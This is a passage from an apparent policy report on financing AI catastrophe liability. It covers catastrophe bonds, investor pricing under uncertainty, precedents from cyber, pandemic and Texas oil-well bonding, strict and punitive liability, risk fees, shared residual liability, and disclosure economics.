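Developers also could not simply sell more bonds. *Cat bond issuance hits $20bn at fastest pace in 2026* (Evans, 2026) reports that the entire catastrophe bond market passed $66 billion for the first time in November 2026. Covering $100 billion, more than that whole market, would cost $10 billion to $14 billion a year at the plan's prices.

A small bond might still produce a useful price. If a closed developer had to pay 14% on $100 million of cover and an open one paid 10%, the closed developer would save $4 million a year by opening up. That is more than the starting price of about $1 million that Brundage and colleagues gave for a moderately deep audit. But it is trivial for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, which may value its secrets at far more.

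### How uncertainty raises the price

Another proposal would let each developer define the disaster its bond covers. The proposal's simple model of how investors would set the return shows when openness would make a bond cheaper.

Let *Z* be the impact of an AI system, with negative numbers for harm. Investors lose everything if *Z* is at or below a threshold, *τ*. They believe that *Z* follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve, with mean *μ* and spread *s*. A larger *s* means that they are less certain about the system's impact. The probability that they lose their money is

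*p = 1 / (1 + e^((μ − τ)/s))*.

An investor with $1 can buy a safe asset, which pays back *r*, or the bond, which pays back *R* if there is no disaster and nothing if there is. The investor values having *w* dollars at 1 − *e*^(−*aw*), where a larger *a* means a stronger dislike of risk. The bond and the safe asset are equally attractive when

*(1 − p)(1 − e^(−aR)) = 1 − e^(−ar)*.

If the bond were more attractive than this, investors would rush to buy it and the developer could offer less. The return therefore settles at

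*R = −(1/a) ln(1 − (1 − e^(−ar)) / (1 − p))*.

The table shows what happens when investors become less certain, assuming *a* = 1, a safe return of 1.04 (the dollar back plus 4%), a mean impact of 0 and a threshold of −4. The middle row is the return that would satisfy an investor who cared only about the average outcome.

| | *s* = 1 | *s* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a disaster | 1.8% | 11.9% |
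| Return with no dislike of risk | 1.06 | 1.18 |
| Return the investor requires | 1.07 | 1.32 |

Doubling the uncertainty raises the required profit from about 7% to 32%, although the system's mean impact is the same. About half of the increase covers a higher expected loss, because a wider curve makes disasters more likely. The rest compensates for the investor's risk aversion. The investor has a definite probability in mind in both cases, so neither half is a charge for ambiguity. An investor who also disliked not knowing the probability would demand a higher profit.

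Another reason the 32% figure is probably too high is that the model's investor puts everything into one bond. A fund that invested 1% of its money would be much less concerned about a loss, and if AI disasters were unrelated to its other investments, it might accept a return close to 1.18.

A more serious limit is that the calculation holds the mean fixed, while disclosure can give investors bad news as well as make them more certain. If a developer opens its records and this cuts *s* from 2 to 1 but lowers investors' estimate of the mean from 0 to −2, the required return is still 1.32, because the probability depends only on (*μ* − *τ*)/*s*, which is 2 in both cases. If their estimate falls to −2.5 instead, the return rises to 1.56. Disclosure therefore lowers the required return only for a developer whose records are good enough, and the developer usually knows whether they are before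 investors do.

### Unfamiliar risks that investors have bought

The nearest precedent for a bond covering an AI agent's mistakes is one that Credit Suisse used in 2016 to cover its operational losses, including those from unauthorized trading and computer failures. The insurer Zurich acted as intermediary between the bank and the bond's investors, who could lose money only if the bank's operational losses in a year passed 3.5 billion Swiss francs.

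Investors couldn't fully inspect the source of these losses, just as they couldn't fully inspect a closed AI agent. The high threshold helped because it worked like a very large deductible. But we can't tell from a single deal whether investors would have charged a more open bank less.

Banks also have less reason to repeat the deal. Under the old Advanced Measurement Approach, insurance could reduce a bank's operational risk capital by up to 20%. The current formula gives no credit for holding insurance and only subtracts payouts from the bank's recorded losses.

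Cyber bonds provide better evidence because several have come to market. Since the first ones in 2023, investors have had to price a risk with a short history, new models and the possibility that one flaw affects thousands of customers. The table uses averages from Artemis' *Cyber cat bond “innovation premium” largely eroded*. The multiples are averages across tranches, so they differ slightly from the ratio of the first two columns.

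| Bonds | Expected loss | Spread | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beazley's cyber bonds, 2024 | 1.15% | 12.25% | 10.71 |
| Beazley's cyber bonds, late 2025 | 1.39% | 8.83% | 6.84 |
| All catastrophe bonds, late 2025 | | | 2.44 |

The rating agency AM Best put the average multiple for property bonds, which mostly cover hurricanes and other natural disasters, at 2.97 in 2025. At the whole market's multiple of 2.44, Beazley would have paid a spread of about 3.4% on its latest bonds instead of 8.83%, a difference of roughly $16 million a year on $300 million. Unfamiliarity does not explain all of the difference, because safer bonds tend to have higher multiples whatever they cover. But Artemis finds that cyber bonds pay clearly more than property bonds with similar expected losses.

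The fall from 10.71 to 6.84 is the most encouraging fact here for an opacity charge. Artemis' *Novelty premium in cyber cat bonds has reduced* reports AM Best's suggestion that the drop may be due less to fading novelty than to the sponsors' efforts to inform investors about their portfolios and to be open about their models and prices. If so, investors rewarded openness within two years.

But investors also had plenty of money to put into bonds. By October 2026, spreads across the whole market had fallen to their lowest level since 2017 (Evans, 2026, *Cat bond risk spreads fall to lowest level since 2017*). Strong demand lowers what secretive sponsors pay too. To separate the effect of openness from the effect of demand, someone would have to compare open and secretive cyber sponsors in the same month, and there are too few sponsors for that.

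The plan's spreads for AI bonds look realistic against these prices. Beazley's riskiest tranche had almost the same expected loss as the plan assumes, and its 10.5% spread lies within the plan's range. But the comparison is generous to AI bonds, because cyber insurers could show investors about two decades of claims. A bond that AXA XL sold in 2026 points to a lower price. It was the first to cover terrorism in the United States, and Artemis reports a combined expected loss of 2.16% and a spread of 6%. The word "combined" suggests that the bond also covered other risks, so it is only weak evidence that investors will cover malicious acts at ordinary prices.

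The World Bank's pandemic bonds show how strict triggers can block a payout. In 2017, the bank raised $320 million from investors to help poor countries respond to outbreaks, and added $105 million of cover through derivatives. Investors ordered well over the amount on offer. To prevent false alarms, the triggers required an outbreak to last at least 12 weeks, to keep growing and to cause at least 20 deaths in a second country. Ebola killed more than 2,200 people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo between 2018 and 2020, but the outbreak did not trigger a payout from the bonds because too few people died in a second country.

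Covid-19 triggered a payout of about $196 million, but only in April 2020, when the disease had already spread around the world. Critics objected that the money arrived too late to serve its purpose of helping contain an outbreak. An AI bond with a similar waiting period could compensate victims, but it could not pay for an emergency response while an agent was still emptying accounts. The World Bank also had death counts from outside its own organization, whereas the main evidence for many AI incidents would be the developer's logs.

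### Who should write the trigger?

The proposal behind the model lets the developer define what counts as a disaster, on the grounds that nobody can list every way an AI system might go wrong. Auditors would rate the definition, but the developer would pay them, which creates a conflict of interest. If the definition was too vague, too lenient or too narrow, investors would supposedly demand a higher return or refuse to buy.

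Investors dislike vague triggers because they can lead to legal disputes. But investors lose money only when the trigger occurs, so they should welcome a narrow trigger that almost never will. In the model, a closed developer with *s* = 2 must pay a return of 1.32 if its threshold is −4. If it moves the threshold to −8, so that the bond covers only disasters twice as bad, the required return drops to 1.07. That is the same return an open developer with *s* = 1 pays at a threshold of −4, but the closed developer's victims have much less protection.

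Possible victims lose from a narrow trigger, but they have no part in the sale. A regulator could write a common trigger for all developers, which would also make the prices of their bonds comparable. That trigger would have to account for awkward cases. A reader commenting on the AI Frontiers plan asked what should happen if an AI system tricks a person into doing the damage, or if systems from several developers act together.

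AI Frontiers suggests combining two triggers: a measured event would move the collateral into escrow, and a court ruling would later release it to victims. This would keep the money safe during a long trial, but victims would wait as long as they would have without the bond. Investors would also want a higher return for the risk of having their money frozen, which would raise the developer's costs.

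### When AI shares fall at the same time

Investors accept modest returns on hurricane bonds largely because hurricanes don't usually cause stock market crashes, but an AI disaster might well cause a crash. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that, since the launch of ChatGPT, the top AI-related companies have accounted for about three quarters of the returns on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

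A pension fund might hold $300 million in AI shares and $10 million in AI catastrophe bonds. If a disaster halved the value of the shares and triggered the bonds, the fund would lose $150 million on the shares and the $10 million in bonds. It would therefore want a higher coupon on the AI bonds than on hurricane bonds with the same expected loss.

AI Frontiers concedes the point but suggests that investors could collect the coupon while betting against technology shares. To cover the $10 million loss, though, the fund would have to bet against $20 million of AI shares. If those shares rose by 10% in an ordinary year, the bet would lose $2 million, more than the $1.2 million that a 12% coupon would pay. A hedge fund that already bets against AI shares would be a more natural buyer, because the coupon would offset some of its losses in years when the shares rise.

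This makes the coupon a poor measure of opacity, because investors would quote a single price that reflects both their ignorance and the stock market. A developer can lower only the part that reflects their ignorance, by giving them more information.

### What would a failed sale mean?

AI Frontiers argues that if investors refused to buy AI bonds at plausible prices, their refusal would signal that the risk may be higher than developers or regulators have assumed. That is possible, but investors might also refuse because they know too little about the system. With the values used above, no return would attract investors who put the chance of a disaster above about 35%. Investors would put the chance at 38% both for a system that they know well and expect to do harm (*μ* = −3.5, *s* = 1) and for one they know almost nothing about (*μ* = 0, *s* = 8), so neither bond would sell. The developer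 of the first system should probably stop, while the developer of the second may only need an audit.

Bond sales can also stop for reasons unrelated to the risk. In the first nine months of 2026, no insurer sold a new cyber bond in the standard format for large investors. In Artemis' *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time* (2026), an analyst at the modeling firm CyberCube said that investors wanted more bonds than sponsors were offering. Ordinary reinsurance had become so cheap that insurers didn't need the bonds. Beazley returned to the market in late November, seeking at least $200 million from a cyber bond, according to Artemis' *Beazley returns with $200m target for fifth PoleStar Re cyber catastrophe bond* (2026).

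A better test would be to offer a bond with the same trigger before and after an audit. If investors refused the first and bought the second, lack of information was probably the obstacle. If they refused both, the audit might have confirmed their fears, or they might have distrusted the auditor. A single developer's result could be misleading because an audit can reveal more risk than investors expected. But the average fall in the coupon across many developers would be a reasonable estimate of what opacity had cost them.

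Bonds can add only so much, because someone must still audit the system. Trout and colleagues doubt that investors could price the risk correctly on their own, since developers know far more than anyone else and somebody must still do the costly work of assessing it. Investors could take on a risk that insurers understand but find too large. If insurers refuse a closed system because they can't see inside it, investors have the same problem and usually less expertise.

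Governments could reduce some of the uncertainty without the developers' help. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) agree that insurers and bond investors lack data on AI losses, and suggest copying an exercise from the American terrorism insurance program. Each year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack and requires all but the smallest insurers in the program to estimate what it would cost them. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a cargo plane into data centers in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. The program costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year to run.

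A similar exercise for AI could help investors judge how much of a bond a given disaster would consume. To judge how likely the disaster is, they would still need to know how the developer's systems behave, because the Treasury's exercise asks insurers to assume that the attack has happened.

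## Could developers be made to post liability bonds?

If investors refuse to buy a developer's catastrophe bond, it gives potential victims no protection. A legislature could instead require the developer to put up the money itself before releasing a system. Governments already require this of oil drillers and mining companies, which might go bankrupt before cleaning up their sites.

### Deposits, guarantees and promises

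The table gives several ways a company can show that it will be able to pay, taken from a list by the Smart Prosperity Institute (2018), a Canadian research group.

| Form | Where the money comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cash deposit, escrow account or trust fund | The account | It ties up the company's money |
| Claim on a valuable asset, such as real estate | Sale of the asset | The asset may lose its value |
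| Surety bond, bank guarantee or insurance | The surety, bank or insurer | It may refuse companies it cannot judge |
| Self-insurance or a parent company's guarantee | The company or its parent | The promise may be worthless in a bankruptcy |
| Membership of a fund or pool | The other members | The members may all fail at once |

A surety bond is a contract under which a third party, the surety, takes responsibility for a company's debt if the company does not pay it (Taxpayers for Common Sense, 2025). An insurer expects to pay some claims out of its premiums, but a surety usually expects the company to repay any claim it covers. The surety therefore cares about the company's finances as well as its safety, and it may ask for collateral. Insurers sought $105 million of collateral from one Texas oil driller and did not get it, according to Business Insurance's *Insurers denied $105 million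 in collateral from Texas oil driller*.

Suppose a regulator makes both payment companies post a $10 million bond. If capital costs 10% a year and money in escrow earns 4%, a cash deposit costs $600,000 a year. A surety that has studied the open company's agent might charge 2%, or $200,000, and ask for no collateral. If no surety will guarantee the closed company without full collateral, the closed company might as well deposit the cash. It then pays $400,000 a year more than the open company to meet the same requirement.

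### Depositing the worst case

Costanza and Perrings (1990), in *A flexible assurance bonding system for improved environmental management*, proposed a much larger bond for activities that might damage the environment. On top of charges for known damage, a company would deposit money equal to the current best estimate of the largest damage it could cause. The company would get the deposit back, with part of the interest, only if it proved that the damage had not happened or would not happen. Otherwise the money would pay for repairs and compensate victims.

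An assurance bond reverses the usual burden of proof by keeping the developer's money in escrow until the uncertainty about harm is resolved. In an ordinary lawsuit, uncertainty tends to help the defendant, because a victim who cannot show what went wrong will probably lose.

The proposal suits new technologies because it doesn't require estimating probabilities. As Perrings argues in *Environmental Bonds and the Incentive to Research*, we have no basis for listing the possible outcomes of an unprecedented activity, let alone their probabilities. The only source of information is research done beforehand, and the bond gives the company a reason to pay for it.

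For example, suppose the closed company's agent could send $10 million to criminals before anyone noticed, so the company deposits $10 million at a cost of $600,000 a year. If it proves that its bank will block transfers beyond a total of $2 million, it gets $8 million back and saves $480,000 a year. It would therefore buy any such control that cost less than $480,000 a year, regardless of how likely a loss was.

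A company that relies on a clean record will wait much longer. Suppose the regulator returns the deposit once the chance of a wrong payment is below 1% a year. An agent that makes 10,000 payments a year could then make no more than one wrong payment in a million. By the rule used earlier, the company would need 3 million clean payments to show this, which would take 300 years unless realistic tests could replace most of the payments.

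It is easier to prove that damage has not happened. Once suppliers confirm that they received last year's payments, the company could reclaim the part of the bond that covered those payments. A developer that has published a model's weights has no such end date, because people can use and alter the model indefinitely.

A general-purpose model might also cause more damage than any deposit could cover. Trout and colleagues imagine a $100 billion disaster, and a bond for that amount would cost $6 billion a year at a net cost of 6%. A legislature would have to either ban such models or accept a bond that covers only part of the harm.

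### Cash, disputes and seizures

*Limits to Environmental Bonds* (Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy, 1991) examines three limits to the use of such bonds: liquidity constraints, moral hazard and legal restrictions. It draws on research in labor economics, which had studied a similar arrangement in which a worker posts a bond and loses it for shirking.

The most obvious problem is liquidity. A start-up with $3 million in the bank cannot deposit $10 million, however good its agent is. The company could instead pay 2% of its sales into a trust fund until the fund reached $10 million, but victims would have little protection in the early years, when outsiders know least about the agent.

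Bonds can create moral hazard for whoever holds them. An employer that keeps forfeited bonds gains by accusing workers of shirking, and a regulator that kept forfeited money could gain by declaring that an agent had caused harm. The regulator may also refuse a refund because nobody will blame it for keeping the money, while an accident soon after a refund could end careers. A company that expects this has less reason to fund research, since good results may not get its deposit back. Sending forfeited money only to victims and having an independent tribunal decide on refunds would remove some of these incentives.

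Legal restrictions matter because a legislature must write down what counts as harm and who caused it. Shogren and colleagues give the example of many farms polluting the same water, where it is hard to tell which farm is responsible. AI has a similar problem when a developer's model, another firm's software and a customer's careless settings all contribute to one bad payment.

### What a bond requirement did in Texas

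The best evidence on bonds comes from the Texas oil and gas industry. In 2001 the state passed a law requiring all operators to post a bond, and from March 2002 each operator had to comply when it renewed its annual license. Boomhower (2019) used the change in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* to measure what happens when it is harder for firms to escape liability through bankruptcy.

Many small firms left. The table shows the share of operators that left the industry each year, from Boomhower's online appendix.

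| Year from March | Smallest fifth of firms | Largest fifth of firms |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 10.0% | 5.3% |
| 2001 | 16.5% | 7.0% |
| 2002 (bonds required) | 28.3% | 7.1% |
| 2003 | 8.4% | 4.3% |

The increase in 2001 may be an early response to the law, or it may have another cause. Boomhower compares the months just before and after March 2002 and finds that the requirement raised exits among all firms by about five to seven percentage points. A comparison with Louisiana, which had no such change, gives 7.5 points.

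Much of the oil stayed in production under new owners. Among the smallest 60% of firms, 15.6% of leases changed hands in the year the requirement took effect, compared with 9.0% in nearby years. Output at the smallest 80% of firms fell by about 5%. Boomhower thinks some of the lost production may have been worth less than its cost to society.

Environmental harm fell sharply. Firms that left the industry after the requirement abandoned 65% fewer wells per lease than firms that left before it. Violations of water protection rules fell by 25%, and blowouts (uncontrolled releases of oil or gas) fell by 69%, or by 51% in the comparison with Louisiana. Boomhower measured violations and blowouts from June 2001, when the law passed, so those two declines include nine months before any firm had to comply. Firms may have been preparing for the requirement, but something else could have contributed.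 Boomhower also checked the other Texas oil and gas rules of 2001 and 2002 and found them mostly procedural.

Sureties seem to have done much of the screening of drillers in Texas. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), premiums depended on a driller's safety record and its ability to pay for environmental damage, and the small drillers with the worst records left the market. The state's own rules were cruder, and a later official review found that the required bond amounts ignored the risk that an operator would abandon its wells, according to the law firm Graves Dougherty Hearon & Moody. A legislature could likewise set a simple bond for AI agents and let sureties judge which owners to trust. But Texas sureties could look up a driller's violations, and a new agent has no such history.

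The exit of small firms would be less welcome in AI than in Texas, where production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. Nobody has shown that large AI developers are safer than small ones, and the large developers' models are the most likely source of a disaster. If a bond drove small developers out, more customers would also depend on the same few models and be exposed to the same flaws.

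Some of the firms that left may have been safe but short of money. Supporters of a 2003 bill to relax the Texas rules said many small producers could not get bonds at a reasonable price, according to the Texas House Research Organization. The bill's supporters had an interest in saying so, but a shortage of sureties would be a danger in a market as new as AI.

### Bonds that fall short

The Texas requirement did not solve the problem for good. Graves Dougherty Hearon & Moody report that the number of orphan wells, which have no solvent owner to plug them, fell from 18,000 in 2002 to 7,000 in 2010 but was back up to 9,715 by 2015. Insurance Journal's *Low-Producing Oil Wells Cause Headaches for Texans* (2026) puts it at more than 11,000. (The article calls this a record, so it may be counting differently.)

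Bonds are often far too small. On federal land, an oil and gas operator can cover all its wells in a state with a single minimum bond of $500,000. Plugging a well typically costs $20,000 to $180,000, so that bond would pay for between 2 and 25 wells. Public Citizen's *Fueling Failure* found that drillers in large oil and gas bankruptcies from 2018 to 2020 had bonds of $281 million against environmental liabilities of $1.6 billion by their own estimates, or about 18 cents for each dollar owed.

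Regulators can adjust the size of a bond to the risk. The federal government may ask for a larger bond when an oil and gas operator has a history of violations or when there are other risk factors, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Federal Oil and Gas Bonding* (2026). The Environmental Defense Fund's *States are taking action to stop future orphaned wells* (2026) describes how Utah now requires larger bonds from companies with many low-producing or at-risk wells. An AI rule could likewise treat missing evidence as a risk factor, for example by doubling the bond of an owner who refused an audit.

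Companies can also sell the liability to a buyer that will never pay it. In *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman studied hundreds of thousands of wells in four states and found that low-revenue wells were especially likely to pass to low-revenue firms. Five years after a sale, idle wells were five percentage points less likely to be plugged than wells that had stayed with their owner, according to the NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026). Wells sold by large firms to small ones were about nine points less likely to be plugged than wells that large firms kept. Some of these sales make sense because small firms can run an old well more cheaply. But a seller's bond for an AI system should stay in place until the buyer has posted its own. Otherwise, a developer could move an aging model into a company with no money.

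The weakest form of bond is a company's own promise to pay. *Rethinking the Function of Financial Assurance for End-of-Life Obligations* (Mackie and Besco, 2020) lists these "self-bonds" among the forms that energy companies commonly use. American coal companies that passed a test of financial strength could guarantee their own cleanup this way. Peabody Energy, Arch Coal and Alpha Natural Resources had all done so before they went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016. Regulators had excused them from setting money aside because they looked healthy, but when coal prices collapsed, both the companies and their guarantees became doubtful. *Environmental Repair in the Energy Transition* describes a legal arms race in which fossil fuel companies try to delay or escape their duty to restore land, leaving dozens of "zombie" mines in Kentucky.

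A leading AI developer would easily pass a test of financial strength. The developer in the earlier example was worth $200 billion until its model caused $20 billion of harm. Its victims then received 43 cents on the dollar, and a regulator that had accepted its self-bond would have gained nothing from it.

### What the law makes a bond worth

*Financial Responsibility for Environmental Obligations* (Boyd, 2001) describes bonding rules as a way to make polluters bear the costs they cause by requiring them to show in advance that they can pay compensation. But an ordinary liability bond, like liability insurance, pays only if the law holds the company responsible, and an AI system's opacity can prevent that.

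If victims could prove fault against a closed company in only one case in five, its bond would give it only a fifth of the intended incentive to be careful. Costanza and Perrings's assurance bond avoids this problem by putting the burden of proof on the company.

The European Union has moved partway toward that. Its new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. A victim with a plausible claim can ask a court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and the court presumes a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court must also presume a defect, or its causal link to the harm, if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the victim has shown that it is likely. Manufacturers can rebut these presumptions.

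In effect, the directive penalizes opacity after an accident, since a developer that cannot explain its system may lose a case that a developer that can explain its system would win. However, it does not require a bond or insurance, so a victim can win a case against a company that cannot pay the damages. It also covers only harm to individuals, such as injury and damage to personal property. A business that lost money because an AI agent paid the wrong supplier would have to rely on other law.

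American proposals go further for the largest disasters. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill from a group that campaigns for stricter AI laws, would make developers of the most advanced AI models strictly liable, so victims would not have to prove fault or a defect. The rule would apply when a model caused at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, significant disruption to critical infrastructure or $1 billion of property damage. Developers could not pass this liability to customers by contract, and a developer that released its model's weights would remain liable for five years for catastrophes it could reasonably have foreseen.

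The institute argues mainly that opacity prevents victims from proving what happened inside a developer's laboratory. But its list of key provisions contains no duty to insure or post a bond, so the judgment-proof problem remains. The thresholds also mean that families might have to prove negligence by a closed developer after an accident with 99 deaths, but not after one with 100.

Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, combine strict liability for some AI harms with compulsory insurance for some uses. They also point out that the legally responsible party may be the wrong one to ask for a bond. A developer or provider will generally be liable when its system fails or pursues the wrong goal. If a terrorist misuses the system, however, the terrorist is liable, and courts will not be able to collect much in damages. The developer's bond would not compensate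 those victims unless the law also made the developer liable.

### The cost of making liability stricter

Strict liability would make bonds pay out more often, so sureties and insurers would charge more. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability could leave the people it is meant to protect worse off. Many victims already have health insurance or other cover. If the company's insurer must pay for the same injuries, customers pay for a second layer of insurance through higher prices.

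Suppose AI products cause $10 million of injuries a year and victims can prove fault for $2 million of them. Strict liability makes the companies more careful, so injuries fall to $9 million, but liability insurers must now pay for all of them. If insurers spend 40 cents on lawyers and administration for each dollar they pay out, those expenses rise from $0.8 million to $3.6 million, so society spends an extra $2.8 million to prevent $1 million of harm.

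Strict liability would be the better rule in this example if it prevented more than about $2.3 million of injuries, since the insurers' bill would then be smaller too. Geistfeld's argument is strongest for ordinary injuries to people with good insurance. It is weaker for disasters too large for the victims' own insurers to cover, and for businesses whose policies exclude AI.

### Punishing the near miss

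Gabriel Weil has also proposed using punitive damages (money a court awards on top of compensation) to address disasters too large for anyone to pay for. Courts would charge the developer for the risk of catastrophe when a smaller, related accident occurs, while the developer still has money.

Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm, and its developer could pay only $10 billion. Liability leaves out $990 billion of the harm, which amounts to $99 million a year on average. If the same flaw causes a minor accident about once in ten years, the court would add $990 million to the compensation each time:

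*punitive damages = (1/10,000 × $990 billion) / (1/10) = $990 million*.

On average, the developer would then pay $99 million a year for the part of the risk it could otherwise ignore. A liability bond would have to be large enough to cover these awards, which are much larger than the harm done by the accidents that lead to them.

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, raises several objections. The award would be a new use of punitive damages and might violate the constitutional right to due process. Small accidents that reliably point to a larger risk may be hard to find. Courts would also have to guess the probabilities. In the example, a jury that put the chance of disaster at 1 in 1,000 would award $9.9 billion, and one that put it at 1 in 100,000 would award $99 million. Trout fears that developers would find it safer to spend money on lawyers than on reducing a risk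 that courts estimate so inconsistently.

### Do any AI companies have to show that they can pay?

A few developers already post liability bonds. California requires companies that test driverless cars on public roads to show that they can pay $5 million in damages, through insurance, a surety bond or self-insurance. The amount doesn't depend on how much the company reveals about its software.

Leading developers have concentrated on other kinds of rules. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive outlined legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the most advanced development (Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Neither liability nor insurance is among them. Embedded evaluators are outsiders with access like an employee's, and Anthropic has begun working with some. They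 could make a bond more practical, because a regulator deciding whether to return the deposit would probably learn more from them than from documents the developer had chosen.

### Letting experts set the fee

No bond can cover a disaster that costs more than the developer and its sureties own. For these risks, Trout (who works for AIUC) proposes that the government charge developers in return for promising to pay for the damage. Every developer above a certain level of computing power would have to join and pay a fee for each training run. Trout wants the fees to rise and fall with the risk, unlike the nuclear industry's indemnity fees, which depended on a plant's maximum power output and so gave operators no reason to run a plant more carefully.

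The government would estimate how bad various disasters would be, and experts, including the developers, would estimate in a regular survey how likely each disaster is. If the experts put the chance of a $100 billion disaster at 0.1%, the fee could be $100 million.

People may not answer such a survey honestly or try very hard. Trout would pay them through a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which the economist Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert gives an answer and also predicts how the other experts will answer. The method then rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted:

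*score = ln(actual share giving the answer / average predicted share)*.

Say the question is whether the chance of a disaster is above or below 0.1%. On average, the experts predict that 20% will answer "above," but 40% do. Everyone who answered "above" scores ln(0.4/0.2), or 0.69. "Below" was less common than predicted, at 60% instead of 80%, so it scores ln(0.6/0.8), or −0.29. (The full method also pays for accurate predictions.)

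An expert who believes that most of the others are honest expects to earn the most by saying what she thinks, because people treat their own opinions as evidence about other people's. If she privately thinks the risk is high, she will suspect that others have noticed the same warning signs, and so will expect "above" to be a more common answer than the experts predict on average.

A developer has a strong reason to lie in the survey, since its answers affect its own fee. If one answer could lower a $100 million fee by 2%, the reward for answering honestly would have to exceed $2 million. Trout's other solution is to ignore a developer's answers when calculating that developer's fee. He would also make sure that most respondents were independent, fine anyone who colluded and reward whistleblowers.

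The harder problem is that the method rewards honest answers, but honest experts may know too little about the risk. The people who know most about a closed system are the developer's own staff, and the survey may ignore what they say about it. Rivals and independent experts would mostly be guessing. Trout sees an advantage here, because the survey would let developers reveal how worried they are without revealing their secrets. That helps with risks the whole industry shares, but less with a flaw that only one developer knows about.

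The wording of the questions also determines whether the fee depends on opacity. Trout's sample question is about an AI trained with a given amount of computing power, and a fee based on computing power alone would be the same for open and closed developers. The government could instead ask experts about each developer and base the fee on a high percentile of their answers. If experts disagreed more about a closed system, its developer would then pay more, even if the average answer were the same.

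Trout recommends spending the fees on safety research through a matching formula that favors projects with many backers. If one developer gives $3 million to a project, the government adds nothing. If three developers give $1 million each, the formula adds the square roots of the gifts and squares the total, so the project gets $9 million. This could pay for research into how models work that no developer wants to fund alone.

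A government might not survive the worst disasters, so its promise to pay compensation for them means little. The fee would then work as a tax on risk, which could still make developers more careful even if nobody received compensation.

### Making rivals pay the rest

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that the other leading developers, instead of the government, pay any damages that a developer leaves unpaid. The proposal is based on American guaranty associations, in which insurers cover the claims owed by a failed member. Each developer's share would depend on its riskiness, which a formula could estimate from its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue.

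In the earlier example, $11.3 billion of the $20 billion in claims went unpaid. If four other developers shared that equally, each would owe about $2.8 billion. If one of the four were closed and the formula counted it as twice as risky as the others, it would owe $4.5 billion and the three open developers $2.3 billion each. Friedman's suggested inputs measure size, not opacity, so this would be an addition to his plan. It would be fairly easy to add, because the formula only has to rank developers against one another, not calculate the chance of a disaster.

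Developers might take more risks if they expected rivals to pay. Friedman's simplest solution is to make rivals pay only after the responsible developer has paid all it can. But he worries that this might destroy a company close to a safety breakthrough, or let a less careful buyer acquire its technology. The law could instead make rivals pay damages above a fixed amount and treat their payments as loans that the responsible developer must repay.

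Friedman also argues that some moral hazard would be useful, because developers that suspect a rival of recklessness would have more reason to restrain it. To do that, they would need to know what the rival was doing. A developer that could owe billions because of a competitor's closed system would have good reason to demand an inspection, but his plan relies on developers to negotiate audits among themselves, and the most secretive one could refuse.

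## Would opacity charges reward transparency or only documentation?

Friedman's plan would let a developer refuse an audit, but a well-known argument in economics implies that refusals should be rare. If outsiders take a refusal as a bad sign, every company except the worst benefits from disclosing, so even a modest opacity charge should produce a great deal of transparency.

### When silence is bad news

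Sanford Grossman made this argument in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), as did Paul Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News* (1981). The same logic applies to the earlier example of three insurance customers with expected losses of $5,000, $20,000 and $65,000 a year. The safest company saves $25,000 by sharing its logs, and once it has done so, the second company saves $22,500 by sharing its own. The riskiest company can stay silent, but the insurer can then infer that its expected loss is $65,000.

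This works only if disclosure is cheap. If an audit costs $24,000, the safest company still comes out $1,000 ahead, but the second-safest would spend $24,000 to save $22,500. It therefore stays silent, as does the worst company, and the insurer can't tell them apart. Robert Verrecchia analyzed this kind of costly disclosure in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983). For an AI developer, an audit might also expose trade secrets, which could be worth far more than the auditor's fee.

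Outsiders must also know that a company has something to disclose. Ronald Dye dropped this assumption in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). Suppose an insurer has 600 customers, 200 of each kind, and half of each kind have tested their agents. Disclosure is free, so the tested companies share their results unless they belong to the worst kind. The silent group is then 300 untested companies, with an average expected loss of $30,000, and 100 companies of the worst kind that withheld their results. The insurer can't tell them apart, and the average expected loss for the whole group is $38,750, so each of those 100 companies saves $26,250 a year by staying silent. AI developers are well placed to do this because they can test an agent with forged invoices without any outsider knowing.

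The theory assumes that companies can withhold evidence but not fake it. If the riskiest company could edit its logs and claim an expected loss of $5,000, no one could rely on the safest company's logs either.

Even when companies cannot lie, people may not be suspicious enough of silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in a laboratory experiment, *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* A sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and decided whether to show it to a receiver, who then guessed it. Senders earned more when the guess was higher, and receivers earned more when it was accurate. In theory, senders should show every number above 1, and receivers should treat silence as a 1. Instead, senders showed high numbers and hid low ones, and receivers guessed too high when they saw nothing. Senders had expected this, and they earned more by hiding low numbers.

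Players guessed more skeptically when they learned the true number after every round. Insurers seldom get such feedback about rare disasters. But the actuaries and underwriters in the surveys described earlier charged more when they didn't know the odds, so professionals may be less trusting than players in a laboratory.

A regulator can avoid the problem by fixing the charge for silence in advance. If silence always costs $65,000, the safest company gains $36,000 by buying the $24,000 audit and the second gains $21,000, so both open their agents to auditors. The 100 companies with bad results gain nothing by pretending they never ran a test. The 1,250% risk weight for funds that a bank cannot look into has the same effect. The drawback of both rules is that an honest start-up with no evidence pays as much as a company that is hiding something.

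### When the discount depends on paperwork

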